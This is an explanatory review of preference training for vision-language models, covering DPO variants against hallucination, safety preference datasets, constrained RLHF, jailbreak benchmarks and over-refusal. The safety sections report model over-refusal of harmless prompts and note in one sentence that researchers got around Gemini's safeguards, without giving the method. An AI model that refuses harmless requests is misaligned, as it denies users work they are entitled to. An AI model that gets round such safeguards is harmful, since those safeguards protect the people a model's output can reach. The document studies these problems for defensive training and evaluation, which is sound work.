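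DPO did very little in the setting that produced this result. With the images, it raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and the share of Object HalBench responses with a hallucination rose slightly, from 43.0 to 44.3 per cent. By contrast, DPO on the whole of VLFeedback lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's rate on the same test from 36.0 to 25.3 per cent. So the experiment shows that a small gain didn't depend on the images, but not that the images never matter in DPO.

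The DPO loss doesn't penalise a policy for learning to prefer one answer's wording regardless of the image, because it compares the two answers for only one image. Here $m$ is the image, $q$ is the prompt, and $\rho(m,q,y)$ is the log-ratio of answer $y$'s probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. For the photo of three cups and a closed laptop, log-ratios of +2 for the accurate description and −3 for the faulty one give a loss of 0.47 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the photo instead showed four cups and an open laptop, the "faulty" description would be the right one, but a policy that had learned only to prefer the wording would still have log-ratios of +2 and −3.

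The same gap affects other inputs. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) points out that when developers add a caption to help the model, DPO doesn't require the preference to depend on that caption.

### Changing the image and keeping the answer

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first keeps the chosen answer fixed and changes the image:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(m_w,q,y_w) - \rho(m_l,q,y_w)]\big).$$

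Here $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is a worse match for the answer. Suppose $m_l$ is a crop of the photo that shows one cup and a corner of the desk. If the policy ignores the image, the accurate description has the same log-ratio with either image, say +2, so the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69. A preference for certain wording can't reduce the loss, because the description is the same with both images. If training lowers the log-ratio with the crop to −1 while the log-ratio with the original stays at +2, the difference is 3 and the loss falls to 0.55.

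The second term, the anchor, deals with DPO's indifference to whether the chosen answer becomes more or less probable:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(m_w,q,y_w) - \delta\big).$$

Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0. Log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one give the same DPO loss as −1 and −6, but the anchor loss is 0.60 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. The anchor pushes the chosen answer's reward to be positive, but the other terms can outweigh it, so Wang and colleagues overstate its effect when they describe it as forcing a positive reward.

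| Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench score | Responses with a hallucination, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| All three | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The image term helps more than the anchor, and the two together help more than the sum of their separate effects. About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from one of the eight question types, questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model gets these questions wrong if it relies on the text more than the image, but the benchmark has only about a dozen of them. On questions about attributes, both DPO and mDPO did worse than the original model.

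The rejected image has to be different enough to make the answer wrong, but not so different that the model can easily distinguish it from the original. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7 per cent, against 27.0 with their standard crop. They describe that crop as "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean keeping that share or cutting it off. They say the result contains too little visual information, which suggests that they kept it. If the crop only removed a strip along one edge, the photo might still show all three cups and the laptop. The description would then still be true, and the model would learn only to prefer the full frame.

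There is also a mathematical objection to the image term. DPO can leave out $\beta \log Z$ because it is the same for two answers to one image and prompt, but *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) points out that it doesn't cancel when the images differ. The image term therefore compares how far training has moved the answer's probability for each image, whereas its derivation from DPO would require comparing the rewards of the two image–answer combinations. This is still a reasonable training objective, and it worked for Bunny, but DPO's theoretical justification doesn't apply to it.

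### Finding a better contrasting image

Many variants followed. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares nine of them and groups such methods by whether they contrast answers, images or both.

*Re-Align* uses a similar photo from the training set in place of a crop. GPT-4o mini first masks the words in the chosen answer that refer to objects, attributes or relationships. The model then fills the gaps using the similar photo, and the result becomes the rejected answer unless it is nearly identical to the chosen answer. In the cups example, the similar photo might show four cups and an open laptop, so the model would write those details into the description. The same photo also serves as the rejected image in a loss like mDPO's.

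The image term made little difference in *Re-Align*'s ablation, which trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with and without it. Accuracy on POPE rose from 88.2 to 88.7 per cent for absent objects chosen at random, but fell by 0.07 points, to 85.2 per cent, for absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The largest gain was on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 66.3 to 68.1 per cent. These results don't support a strong claim that the image term reduces hallucination, at least once the rejected answers are good.

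One possible reason is that a similar photo may not contradict the answer. A photo of another desk with three cups and a closed laptop would be a close match, but the loss would then make a correct description of it less probable. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) raises this objection to retrieval and instead pairs each pathology slide with another real slide for which experts have verified the opposite finding.

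Kim and Yoon's *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary photos. They searched about 17 million images for pairs with almost identical CLIP embeddings but different embeddings from DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. LLaVA's image encoder is a version of CLIP, so it tends to miss these differences. GPT-4o then wrote a question for each of about 5,000 pairs, with a separate answer for each image. The two answers have the same style and differ only where the images do.

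Each answer is therefore right for one image and wrong for the other, and Kim and Yoon train on both directions:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(m_1; y_1 \succ y_2) + L_{\text{DPO}}(m_2; y_2 \succ y_1) + L_{\text{rank}}(y_1) + L_{\text{rank}}(y_2).$$

The first two terms alone remove the incentive to ignore the image. Suppose a policy prefers the "three cups" description by a margin of 0.5 whichever photo it receives. Its loss is 0.47 on the first photo and 0.97 on the second, for a total of 1.45. A policy with no preference has a lower total, 1.39. To get below that, the policy has to reverse its preference when the photo changes. If it prefers the correct description by a margin of 0.5 for each photo, the total is 0.95.

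The ranking terms hold the answer fixed, as in mDPO, but compare three conditions: the matching image, no image and the contrasting image. If the answer's scores in these conditions are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, each equal to $\beta$ times its log-ratio, then

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\left[\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}\right].$$

Training should thus make "three cups" most probable with the right photo, less so with none, and least probable with the photo of four.

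| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Responses with a hallucination, Object HalBench | Responses with a hallucination, AMBER | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7% | 34.7% | 2.01 |
| DPO | 28.3% | 26.8% | 2.42 |
| DPO with cropped images | 26.0% | 23.0% | 2.43 |
| Joint objective | 12.3% | 20.8% | 2.77 |
| Joint objective without ranking | not reported | 24.0% | 2.61 |
| Joint objective in one direction only | not reported | 21.3% | 2.55 |

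All the trained versions used Kim and Yoon's dataset, so the comparison isolates the objective better than most. The ranking matters more on AMBER, and training in both directions matters more on MMHal-Bench. Ordinary DPO already does fairly well here, probably because the answers were written to differ only in what the images show.

The choice of rejected image made much less difference on its own. Kim and Yoon compared five kinds without the rest of their method, and the MMHal-Bench scores ranged from 2.35 for a random image to 2.44 for their contrasting photos. A crop that kept most of the original scored 2.42. The 0.02 gap between the crop and the contrasting photos is only about two points in total across 96 questions, so these results can't establish that carefully matched photos are better than crops. *PEA-DPO* (2026) did find that removing the most important content from the image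 worked better than cropping, rotating, masking random blocks or blacking the image out. The more convincing benefit of Kim and Yoon's photos is that each comes with its own correct answer, unlike a crop.

With this method, LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 68.5 to 63.7 per cent, although its scores on three other general tests rose. Kim and Yoon attribute the fall to the many ScienceQA questions that depend on knowledge rather than on an image.

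### Giving some pairs more weight

Developers can also make the image matter more in training by changing the weight of each word or pair. RLHF-V gave extra weight to the segments that annotators had corrected by hand. *BTS* (2026) automates a similar step. The model answers each question without the image, and that guess becomes the rejected answer unless it contains the correct answer. The method then compares the model's predictions with and without the image to find content words that look like guesses, and gives those words extra weight.

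The MM-RLHF project weights whole pairs. Its reward model scores both answers, and the difference, the margin, sets $\beta$ for that pair:

$$\beta(\text{margin}) = \beta_0\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k \times \text{margin}})\big).$$

The default settings are $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $w = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$. A close pair with a margin of 0.5 then gets a $\beta$ of 0.111, and a clear pair with a margin of 4 gets 0.143. $\beta$ stays below 0.15 however large the margin is, so one extreme score can't dominate training.

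The rule is meant to make the policy learn more from pairs whose labels are more certain. At the start of training, the clear pair's update is 29 per cent larger than the close pair's. But a larger $\beta$ also makes the updates shrink sooner as the policy learns a pair, so once the log-ratios of the two answers differ by more than about 10, the clear pair gets the smaller update.

On four tests, LLaVA-OneVision 7B averaged 74.9 after ordinary DPO with the MM-RLHF data and 76.5 with the weighting, which sets $\beta$ from the reward model's scores. Most of that gain came from LLaVA-Bench, where the score rose from 95.2 to 100.6. Setting $\beta$ from the policy's own log-ratios instead gave an average of 74.3, slightly below ordinary DPO.

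The weighting itself may not have produced the whole gain. The best of the nine settings tested, with an average of 76.6, was $w = 0.1$ and $k = 1$. At that setting $\beta$ can never exceed 0.11, so the weights of any two pairs differ by less than 10 per cent. Such a small change seems unlikely to add 1.7 points, and some of the difference may be variation between training runs.

A large margin also doesn't mean that a pair teaches the model about the image. If the reward model favours long answers, the rule will put more weight on pairs that differ in length. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, base their weights on the mistakes themselves. GPT-4V finds the hallucinations in the policy's description and corrects them with as few changes as possible. Each faulty sentence then gets a severity score, which is the product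 of two numbers:

- The first is 0.5 if the policy recognises the mistake when asked about the sentence, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't.
- The second is 1 for one type of mistake, with 0.5 added for each further type, and the total is multiplied by 1.2 if any of the mistakes is an invented or misidentified object.

"Four cups stand beside an open laptop" has a wrong number and a wrong attribute, so the second number is 1.5. The severity is 0.75 if the policy recognises the problem immediately and 2.25 if it never does. The average over the faulty sentences, weighted by length, is the pair's severity $s$, which multiplies the rejected answer's part of the loss:

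$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - s\,\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big).$$

As a side effect, this formula changes the probability of words that didn't need correcting. The corrected answer shares most of its words with the original, and in ordinary DPO any words before the first correction cancel out. With a severity of 1.5, they count once in favour and 1.5 times against, so training lowers their probability even though they were correct. With a severity below 1, training raises it.

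Xu and colleagues also multiply the image vectors for the affected regions by $s$ during training to make the model attend to them more, but this weakens those regions when $s$ is below 1. They tested the steps one at a time on LLaVA 1.5 7B.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 47.3% |
| DPO on randomly chosen images | 2.32 | 6.1% |
| DPO on images likely to cause hallucinations | 2.37 | 5.6% |
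| With severity in the loss | 2.51 | 4.5% |
| With severity in the loss and the image vectors | 2.60 | 4.1% |

Ordinary DPO on the corrected descriptions accounts for about 95 per cent of the drop in invented objects. The weighting contributes more on MMHal-Bench, which covers other kinds of mistake. Xu and colleagues didn't try giving every pair the same weight $s$, so the gain might come from changing how strongly training penalises rejected answers in general rather than from ranking mistakes by severity.

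### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

All these methods can use a fixed set of pairs. Alternatively, the current policy can write new answers during training for a judge to rank, which gives DPO some of the benefits of reinforcement learning without a separate reward model. When Amirloo and colleagues compared fixed, fresh and mixed pairs for hallucination, they also measured recall and, with MM-Vet, general ability. Their judge was the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA.

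| Prompts and images | Pairs | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training | 79.0 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| POVID | Fixed | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| POVID | Fresh | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| POVID | Mixed | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| RLHF-V | Fixed | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
| RLHF-V | Fresh | 79.7 | 41.0 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 78.5 | 41.1 | 67.8 |

Small differences on LLaVA-Bench mean little, since Amirloo and colleagues report a score of 79.0 for the untrained model in this comparison and 80.9 in another. The larger differences consistently show that fresh pairs keep the model's general ability close to its starting level, while fixed pairs can raise or lower it substantially.

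With RLHF-V's prompts, fixed and fresh pairs produced almost the same improvement on the version of MMHal-Bench whose judge sees the image, from 2.71 to 3.26 with fixed pairs and 3.27 with fresh ones. The main advantage of fresh pairs was that they avoided the large drop that fixed pairs caused on LLaVA-Bench. Mixing the two helps when the policy can learn something from the fixed pairs that it can't learn from its own answers, as was apparently the case with POVID's.

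A model trained on fresh pairs is also less likely to learn a style instead of using the image, because the same policy writes both answers. But a judge that makes little use of the image will still reward answers for other reasons. Training gave more consistent improvements with the 34-billion-parameter judge, which chose correctly on 91 per cent of held-out VLFeedback pairs, than with the 7-billion-parameter judge, which chose correctly on 79 per cent.

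Fresh pairs also can't correct a mistake that the policy makes every time. MM-RLHF sampled up to eight answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter model, and on some hard multiple-choice questions all eight were wrong.

### Warning signs during training

Wang and colleagues often saw the probability of the chosen answers fall during DPO training, and a falling loss can hide this. Developers should therefore record the average log-ratio of the chosen answers separately from the margin, preferably on pairs held out of training. If the log-ratios of both the chosen and rejected answers are falling, probability is moving to answers that nobody has judged. One remedy is an anchor. Another common one, which the MM-RLHF researchers used, is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers, although one of their three models did better without it.

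Most hallucination scores improve when answers become shorter or vaguer, which makes this change harder to notice. Amirloo and colleagues reported recall for this reason. With mDPO, the share of AMBER's objects that Bunny mentioned fell from 75.6 to 67.4 per cent. Kim and Yoon's method lowered the same measure from 72.1 to 62.0 per cent on Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model than LLaVA 1.5. Wang and colleagues call the drop with mDPO minor next to the improvement in hallucination. Saying less can't explain all of that improvement, because the share of Bunny's object mentions that were wrong also halved, from 9.8 to 4.9 per cent. But a model can achieve part of that reduction by leaving out uncertain objects, including some that are in the image. A loss of eight or ten points would not be minor to a user who needs a complete description.

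The most direct way to check whether the image counts is to repeat the training without images, as Wang and colleagues did, but this requires a second training run. It takes less compute to calculate the DPO margin on held-out pairs with the correct image, with no image and with a contrasting image. If the margin for the cups is 0.5 in all three cases, the policy has learned its preference from the text alone. Some margin may remain without the image even after good training, because rejected answers are sometimes badly written as well as wrong. But the margin should be clearly larger with the correct photo, and it should change sign when the photo shows four cups and an open laptop.

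The same comparison works on benchmarks. Some questions are easy to guess, so a good score without images doesn't by itself prove there is a problem. The developer needs to test the original and trained models with and without the images. If training raises the score by the same amount either way, the improvement doesn't come from better use of the image.

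## Building preference data for safety

A hallucination is a mistake whatever the user wanted, but whether an answer is safe also depends on the request. An and colleagues point out that harm can come from the text, the image, writing hidden in the image, or a combination. For example, "Where does this person live?" is a trivia question when the image is a drawing of Sherlock Holmes, but with a snapshot of a stranger it is a request for help finding someone who may not want to be found. The question is the same and neither picture is harmful by itself, so a judge has to consider the text and image together.

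Ordinary prompts seldom raise such problems, and Li and colleagues think this is why training on all of VLFeedback barely changed safety scores. They therefore ran DPO on the dataset's red-teaming prompts alone, again starting from Qwen-VL-Chat.

They tested the result on RTVLM, which covers racial bias, politics, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The table also shows how LLaVA-RLHF's labels, which reward honesty and helpfulness, affected a different model. Higher scores mean safer responses.

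| RTVLM | Qwen-VL-Chat | After red-teaming pairs | LLaVA before RLHF | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias | 6.38 | 7.89 | 5.51 | 5.41 |
| Politics | 6.89 | 7.24 | 6.67 | 6.56 |
| CAPTCHAs | 7.44 | 8.31 | 7.98 | 5.61 |
| Jailbreaks | 2.14 | 5.31 | 4.86 | 3.54 |
| Average | 5.71 | 7.19 | 6.26 | 5.28 |

Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score on MME rose slightly, from 1,439 to 1,451. LLaVA-RLHF became less safe in all four areas, so labels that reward other qualities don't reliably improve safety.

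More than half of Qwen-VL-Chat's gain came from jailbreaks, where it had been very weak. Even after training, it resisted them less well than LLaVA 1.5 did without any preference training (7.14). The training and test prompts came from separate parts of RTVLM, so the result shows that the model learned to handle these kinds of prompt but gives little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

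### One label for harmlessness and helpfulness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated every step of building *SPA-VL*, a much larger safety dataset with 93,258 training pairs on 31,894 images. They used six search terms for each of 53 kinds of harm to find images in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. Google's Gemini models then wrote three prompts per image: an easy question, a harder question and a statement. Because Gemini tends not to write harmful requests, the researchers had to get around its safeguards for the harder prompts.

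Twelve models answered the prompts, and a safety classifier called MD-Judge rated the answers. For each prompt, the researchers picked two answers from models with different safety ratings, so that the answers would differ meaningfully. GPT-4V then chose the better answer, weighing harmlessness and helpfulness together. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, to reduce position bias. People agreed with its choices in 94 to 98 per cent of the pairs they checked. Agreement was much lower on VLFeedback's red-teaming prompts, perhaps because the answers here differed more clearly.

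A single label doesn't record which criterion decided the choice. MD-Judge rated 42.2 per cent of the rejected answers unsafe, so in about 58 per cent of pairs even the rejected answer was safe by its standard. Helpfulness or the wording of a refusal probably decided many of those pairs. MD-Judge also rated 11.7 per cent of the chosen answers unsafe, so some pairs train the policy to prefer the less harmful of two bad answers.

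The table shows how LLaVA 1.5 7B changed as Zhang, Chen and colleagues increased the number of pairs used for DPO. HarmEval and HelpEval are their own tests, with 265 questions each, and MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful requests with several kinds of image.

| Pairs, approximately | Unsafe answers, HarmEval | Successful attacks, MM-SafetyBench | Win rate against GPT-4V, HelpEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.4% | 19.9% | 24.1% |
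| 1,000 | 26.0% | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 4.5% | 42.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 40.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| 90,000 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 50.6% |

Most of the safety gain came from the first 5,000 pairs, while helpfulness was still improving at 90,000. The rising win rate shows that the model's safety scores did not come from refusing everything. But HelpEval mostly contains requests to follow instructions or give opinions, so a model could do well on it and still refuse harmless questions that look dangerous.

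More varied answers also improved safety. In separate runs with about 10,000 pairs each, attacks from MM-SafetyBench succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time when all the answers came from the three safest models, 6.7 per cent when they came from the five least safe, and 2.5 per cent when they came from all twelve. The safest models provide few examples of what to avoid, while good answers to learn from are scarce among the least safe.

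Training the connection between the image encoder and the language model, as well as the language model itself, reduced successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent with 30,000 pairs. It made almost no difference to text-only attacks. These rates are too low for firm conclusions, but the pattern would make sense if the model had become better at detecting harm in images.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

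Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, argue that SPA-VL's images add little to the harm in its prompts. They tested models on the prompts with and without the images. For Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the image raised the rate of unsafe answers from 4.0 to 10.8 per cent on SPA-VL and from 3.6 to 27.6 per cent on their own dataset, BeaverTails-V.

Their results for LLaVA 1.5 7B support the objection much less strongly. The image raised its rate by almost the same amount on SPA-VL (18.8 points) and BeaverTails-V (21.6 points). They also criticise SPA-VL for having too many safe images, but a dataset needs some because a harmless photo can accompany a harmful request.

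To build BeaverTails-V, researchers searched the web for images in 20 categories of harm and had a model write eight prompts per image. Several models answered about 32,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers picked one answer at random and paired it with the answer least similar to it. They then recorded separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had separated these judgments for text-only models by having crowdworkers rank the same two answers once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

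The safety scale runs from −3 to 3. A refusal with a warning or useful guidance gets 2 or 3, which is higher than the 0 or 1 for a bare refusal. Unsafe answers also have a severity label of minor, moderate or severe.

Ji, Chen and colleagues trained two models on these labels. The reward model $R$ scores helpfulness and uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model $C$ scores harm, and its loss has an extra term. If $y_1$ is the less safe answer and $y_2$ the safer one, and $z$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the loss is

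$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - k\big[\log \sigma(z_1 C(x,y_1)) + \log \sigma(z_2 C(x,y_2))\big].$$

The first part only compares the two answers. The second part pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, with $k$ setting how strongly. This makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, without which a limit on cost would be arbitrary.

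Safety was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2 per cent of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cost model reached 79.3 per cent with 15,000 pairs and improved little after that.

### Training under a limit

With the two models in place, the objective is to make answers as helpful as possible without letting any be harmful:

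$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \text{ for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

Averaging works differently because it lets enough helpfulness make up for any amount of harm. Suppose the policy could give three answers to the question about the stranger:

| Answer | Reward $R$ | Cost $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses without explanation | 1 | −3 |
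| Works out the street from the background | 5 | 1 |
| Refuses, and explains how to reach somebody through official channels | 2 | −1 |

A weighted sum scores each answer as $R - wC$. If $w$ is below 1, the answer that reveals the street wins, and if $w$ is above 1, the bare refusal wins. No fixed weight makes the third answer win. The constraint rules out the second answer, and the third beats the first because it is more helpful.

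The actual training is less strict than this formula. It minimises $-J_R + \lambda J_C$, where $J_R$ is the policy's average reward, $J_C$ its average cost and $\lambda$ the current weight on safety. After each step, the weight changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b),$$

where $b$ is the cost limit and $\alpha$ the step size, and $\lambda$ has to stay between zero and a fixed maximum. Safety thus gets more weight while the average cost is too high and less once it is low enough. Nobody has to choose the right weight in advance.

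But a limit on the average allows very safe answers to offset unsafe ones. With a limit of zero, a policy that revealed the street three-quarters of the time and otherwise refused without explanation would have an average cost of zero and an average reward of 4, twice that of the third answer. The size of the cost model's scores, not just their sign, therefore affects how much harm the limit allows.

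Letting the weight vary helped. When Ji, Chen and colleagues fixed it for Qwen2-VL-7B, results depended heavily on the value they chose, and some runs ended in gibberish. When they let it vary, win rates for both helpfulness and safety ended near 70 per cent whatever its starting value. They still needed the maximum on $\lambda$ because training could collapse without it.

GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training, so 50 per cent means no change. The figures are averages over five sets of safety prompts.

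| Model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |

The paper's headline gains of 34.2 per cent in safety and 34.3 per cent in helpfulness appear to be relative, since a win rate of 67 per cent is 34 per cent higher than one of 50 per cent. A win rate also doesn't measure how many answers are still unsafe.

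The best evidence for labelling helpfulness and safety separately comes from training on only one set of labels. On BeaverTails-V, DPO with the helpfulness labels gave LLaVA 1.5 a safety win rate of 23.5 per cent, so its answers became much less safe. With the safety labels, the rate was 79.3 per cent for DPO and 95.7 per cent for reinforcement learning. Safe RLHF-V, which uses a constrained method, reached only 57.9 per cent for safety on the same prompts, and 77.0 per cent for helpfulness. A developer who cared only about safety would therefore do better with the safety labels alone, while Safe RLHF-V is for developers who also need the model to be useful.

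### Safety as part of a general dataset

MM-RLHF is a broad dataset that includes 1,999 safety prompts. Some come from VLGuard, an earlier collection of harmful image-and-text requests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also added 850 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violence and self-injury, and 500 images altered slightly to make a model describe things that aren't there.

The table shows how LLaVA-OneVision-7B changed after training on the full dataset. Lower percentages are better.

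| Test | Prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful image, model doesn't refuse | 442 | 80.1% | 24.2% |
| Harmful text with a harmless image, model doesn't refuse | 558 | 60.4% | 10.6% |
| Multimodal jailbreaks | 100 | 41.2% | 8.3% |
| Cross-modal jailbreaks | 18 | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written in the image | 600 | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Altered images that cause a particular false description | 100 | 37.0% | 40.0% |
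| Average | | 40.2% | 13.9% |

The first two tests come from VLGuard, which also supplied training data, and they account for two thirds of the drop in the average. On the other four, the average fell from 25.2 to 12.1 per cent, which is still a large improvement and a better guide to how the model would handle prompts from a new source. The average gives the 18 cross-modal jailbreaks as much weight as the 600 written in images.

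One setback was a rise from 37 to 40 per cent on altered images. This is a difference of only three images and could easily be chance, but it is disappointing because the training data included 500 such images. The model's score also fell from 82.0 to 76.0 per cent on 500 questions about recognising dangerous objects and assessing risks, which is harder to dismiss. The model may have become more reluctant to discuss dangerous objects at all, but we can't tell from the score alone.

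Smaller models gained less. The average unsafe rate fell from 65.4 to 47.1 per cent for the 0.5-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision and from 46.6 to 38.9 per cent for InternVL2-1B. The smaller LLaVA-OneVision also became more vulnerable to jailbreaks written in images, whose success rate rose from 26.3 per cent before training to 35.2 per cent after.

The two VLGuard tests count every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe. A model that described a disturbing photo carefully and added a warning would fail, while one that refused to discuss any photo would get a perfect score. Developers who train models to do well on such tests also need one that penalises unnecessary refusals.

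### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means rejecting a harmless prompt because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. It warns that training a text-only model to refuse harmful prompts more often can also make it refuse more harmless ones like this. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) therefore judges defences by both the share of harmful prompts a model refuses, which should be high, and the share of harmless prompts it refuses, which should be low.

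Preference data can include both prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should answer. When the prompt asks where a stranger in a photo lives, the chosen answer declines to work it out and the rejected one offers a guess. When the prompt asks the same about a drawing of Sherlock Holmes, the chosen answer is "221B Baker Street" and the rejected one is a refusal. A model has to use the image to get both pairs right, because always preferring to refuse or always preferring to answer would get one of them wrong.

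Such pairs are hard to make for images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) explains that text-only projects have relied on carefully labelled borderline prompts, but that with images each label depends on subtle details of the picture and text together. It also found that existing safety training, in which a teacher model supervises the policy, can make multimodal reasoning models refuse borderline prompts much more often. Its method aims to improve the balance without specially labelled borderline data.

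One easier way to make look-alikes is to edit harmful prompts. For *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) collected harmful written requests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace the harmful parts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. Two other models checked that the results were safe. The researchers then turned both versions into images of text and asked 18 models to "Describe the image." They made these images for a benchmark, but the same procedure could supply prompts for training.

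They count three outcomes: a direct answer, a refusal, and a safe completion, which describes the image and warns about the harmful text without repeating its details. The last two overlap. The human baseline scores 100 per cent on both, so declining to repeat the harmful text evidently counts as a refusal even when the rest of the answer is helpful. A refusal is therefore a concern only when it isn't also a safe completion.

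| Model | Refusals, harmless text | Refusals, harmful text | Safe completions, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |

Seventeen of the 18 models refused fewer than 2 per cent of the harmless images, so by 2025 simple look-alikes were no longer much of a problem for most models. Models had difficulty with mixed cases, where the request is harmless but the image contains something harmful. GPT-4.1 refused to describe most of those images and almost never gave a safe completion. GPT-5 nearly always described them, usually without a warning.

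Ren and colleagues call such direct answers "defenseless generation of dangerous content", which is too harsh. The images contain harmful requests, not instructions for fulfilling them, so copying out the text gives users little they didn't already have. The test doesn't measure whether a model would go on to carry out the request, which would be more serious.

The move from frequent refusals to direct answers fits a wider trend. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive model releases and found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. But many of the study's prompts ask for help with illegal or unethical acts, so the drop could mean that newer models refuse fewer harmless requests, comply with more harmful ones, or both. Distinguishing these explanations requires a test with matched harmful and harmless prompts.

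How much over-refusal a developer should accept depends on how common and how serious the harmful requests are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful and another 50 are harmless but look harmful. Cutting the unsafe rate from 40.2 to 13.9 per cent, as MM-RLHF did on its tests, would prevent between two and three unsafe answers. If the same training made the model refuse another 20 per cent of the harmless prompts that look harmful, ten users would lose a useful answer. That trade would be worthwhile only if the harms were severe.

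Severity labels can help with this. Ji, Chen and colleagues used their labels to train a separate filter that flags harmful prompts and answers. A version trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels wrongly flagged 47 per cent of safe examples. A version also trained on the three severity levels wrongly flagged 20 per cent, and overall accuracy was 85 per cent, up from 78.

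## Measuring what the trained model gained and lost

Preference training can raise one score and lower another, so a developer who tests only for hallucination may miss declines elsewhere. Published results are hard to compare because most projects trained a different model on a different number of pairs. Amirloo and colleagues removed both differences by training LLaVA 1.6 7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They then repeated the training with each full dataset.

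| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees the image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| RLHF-V, all 5,700 | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| POVID, all 17,000 | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
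| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 43.9 | 66.7 |

Trained on 5,000 pairs, the model mostly improved at what each dataset targets. RLHF-V had the largest side effects, lowering the LLaVA-Bench score by almost nine points and the MM-Vet score by four. Training on VLFeedback changed POPE, MM-Vet and recall by a point or less.

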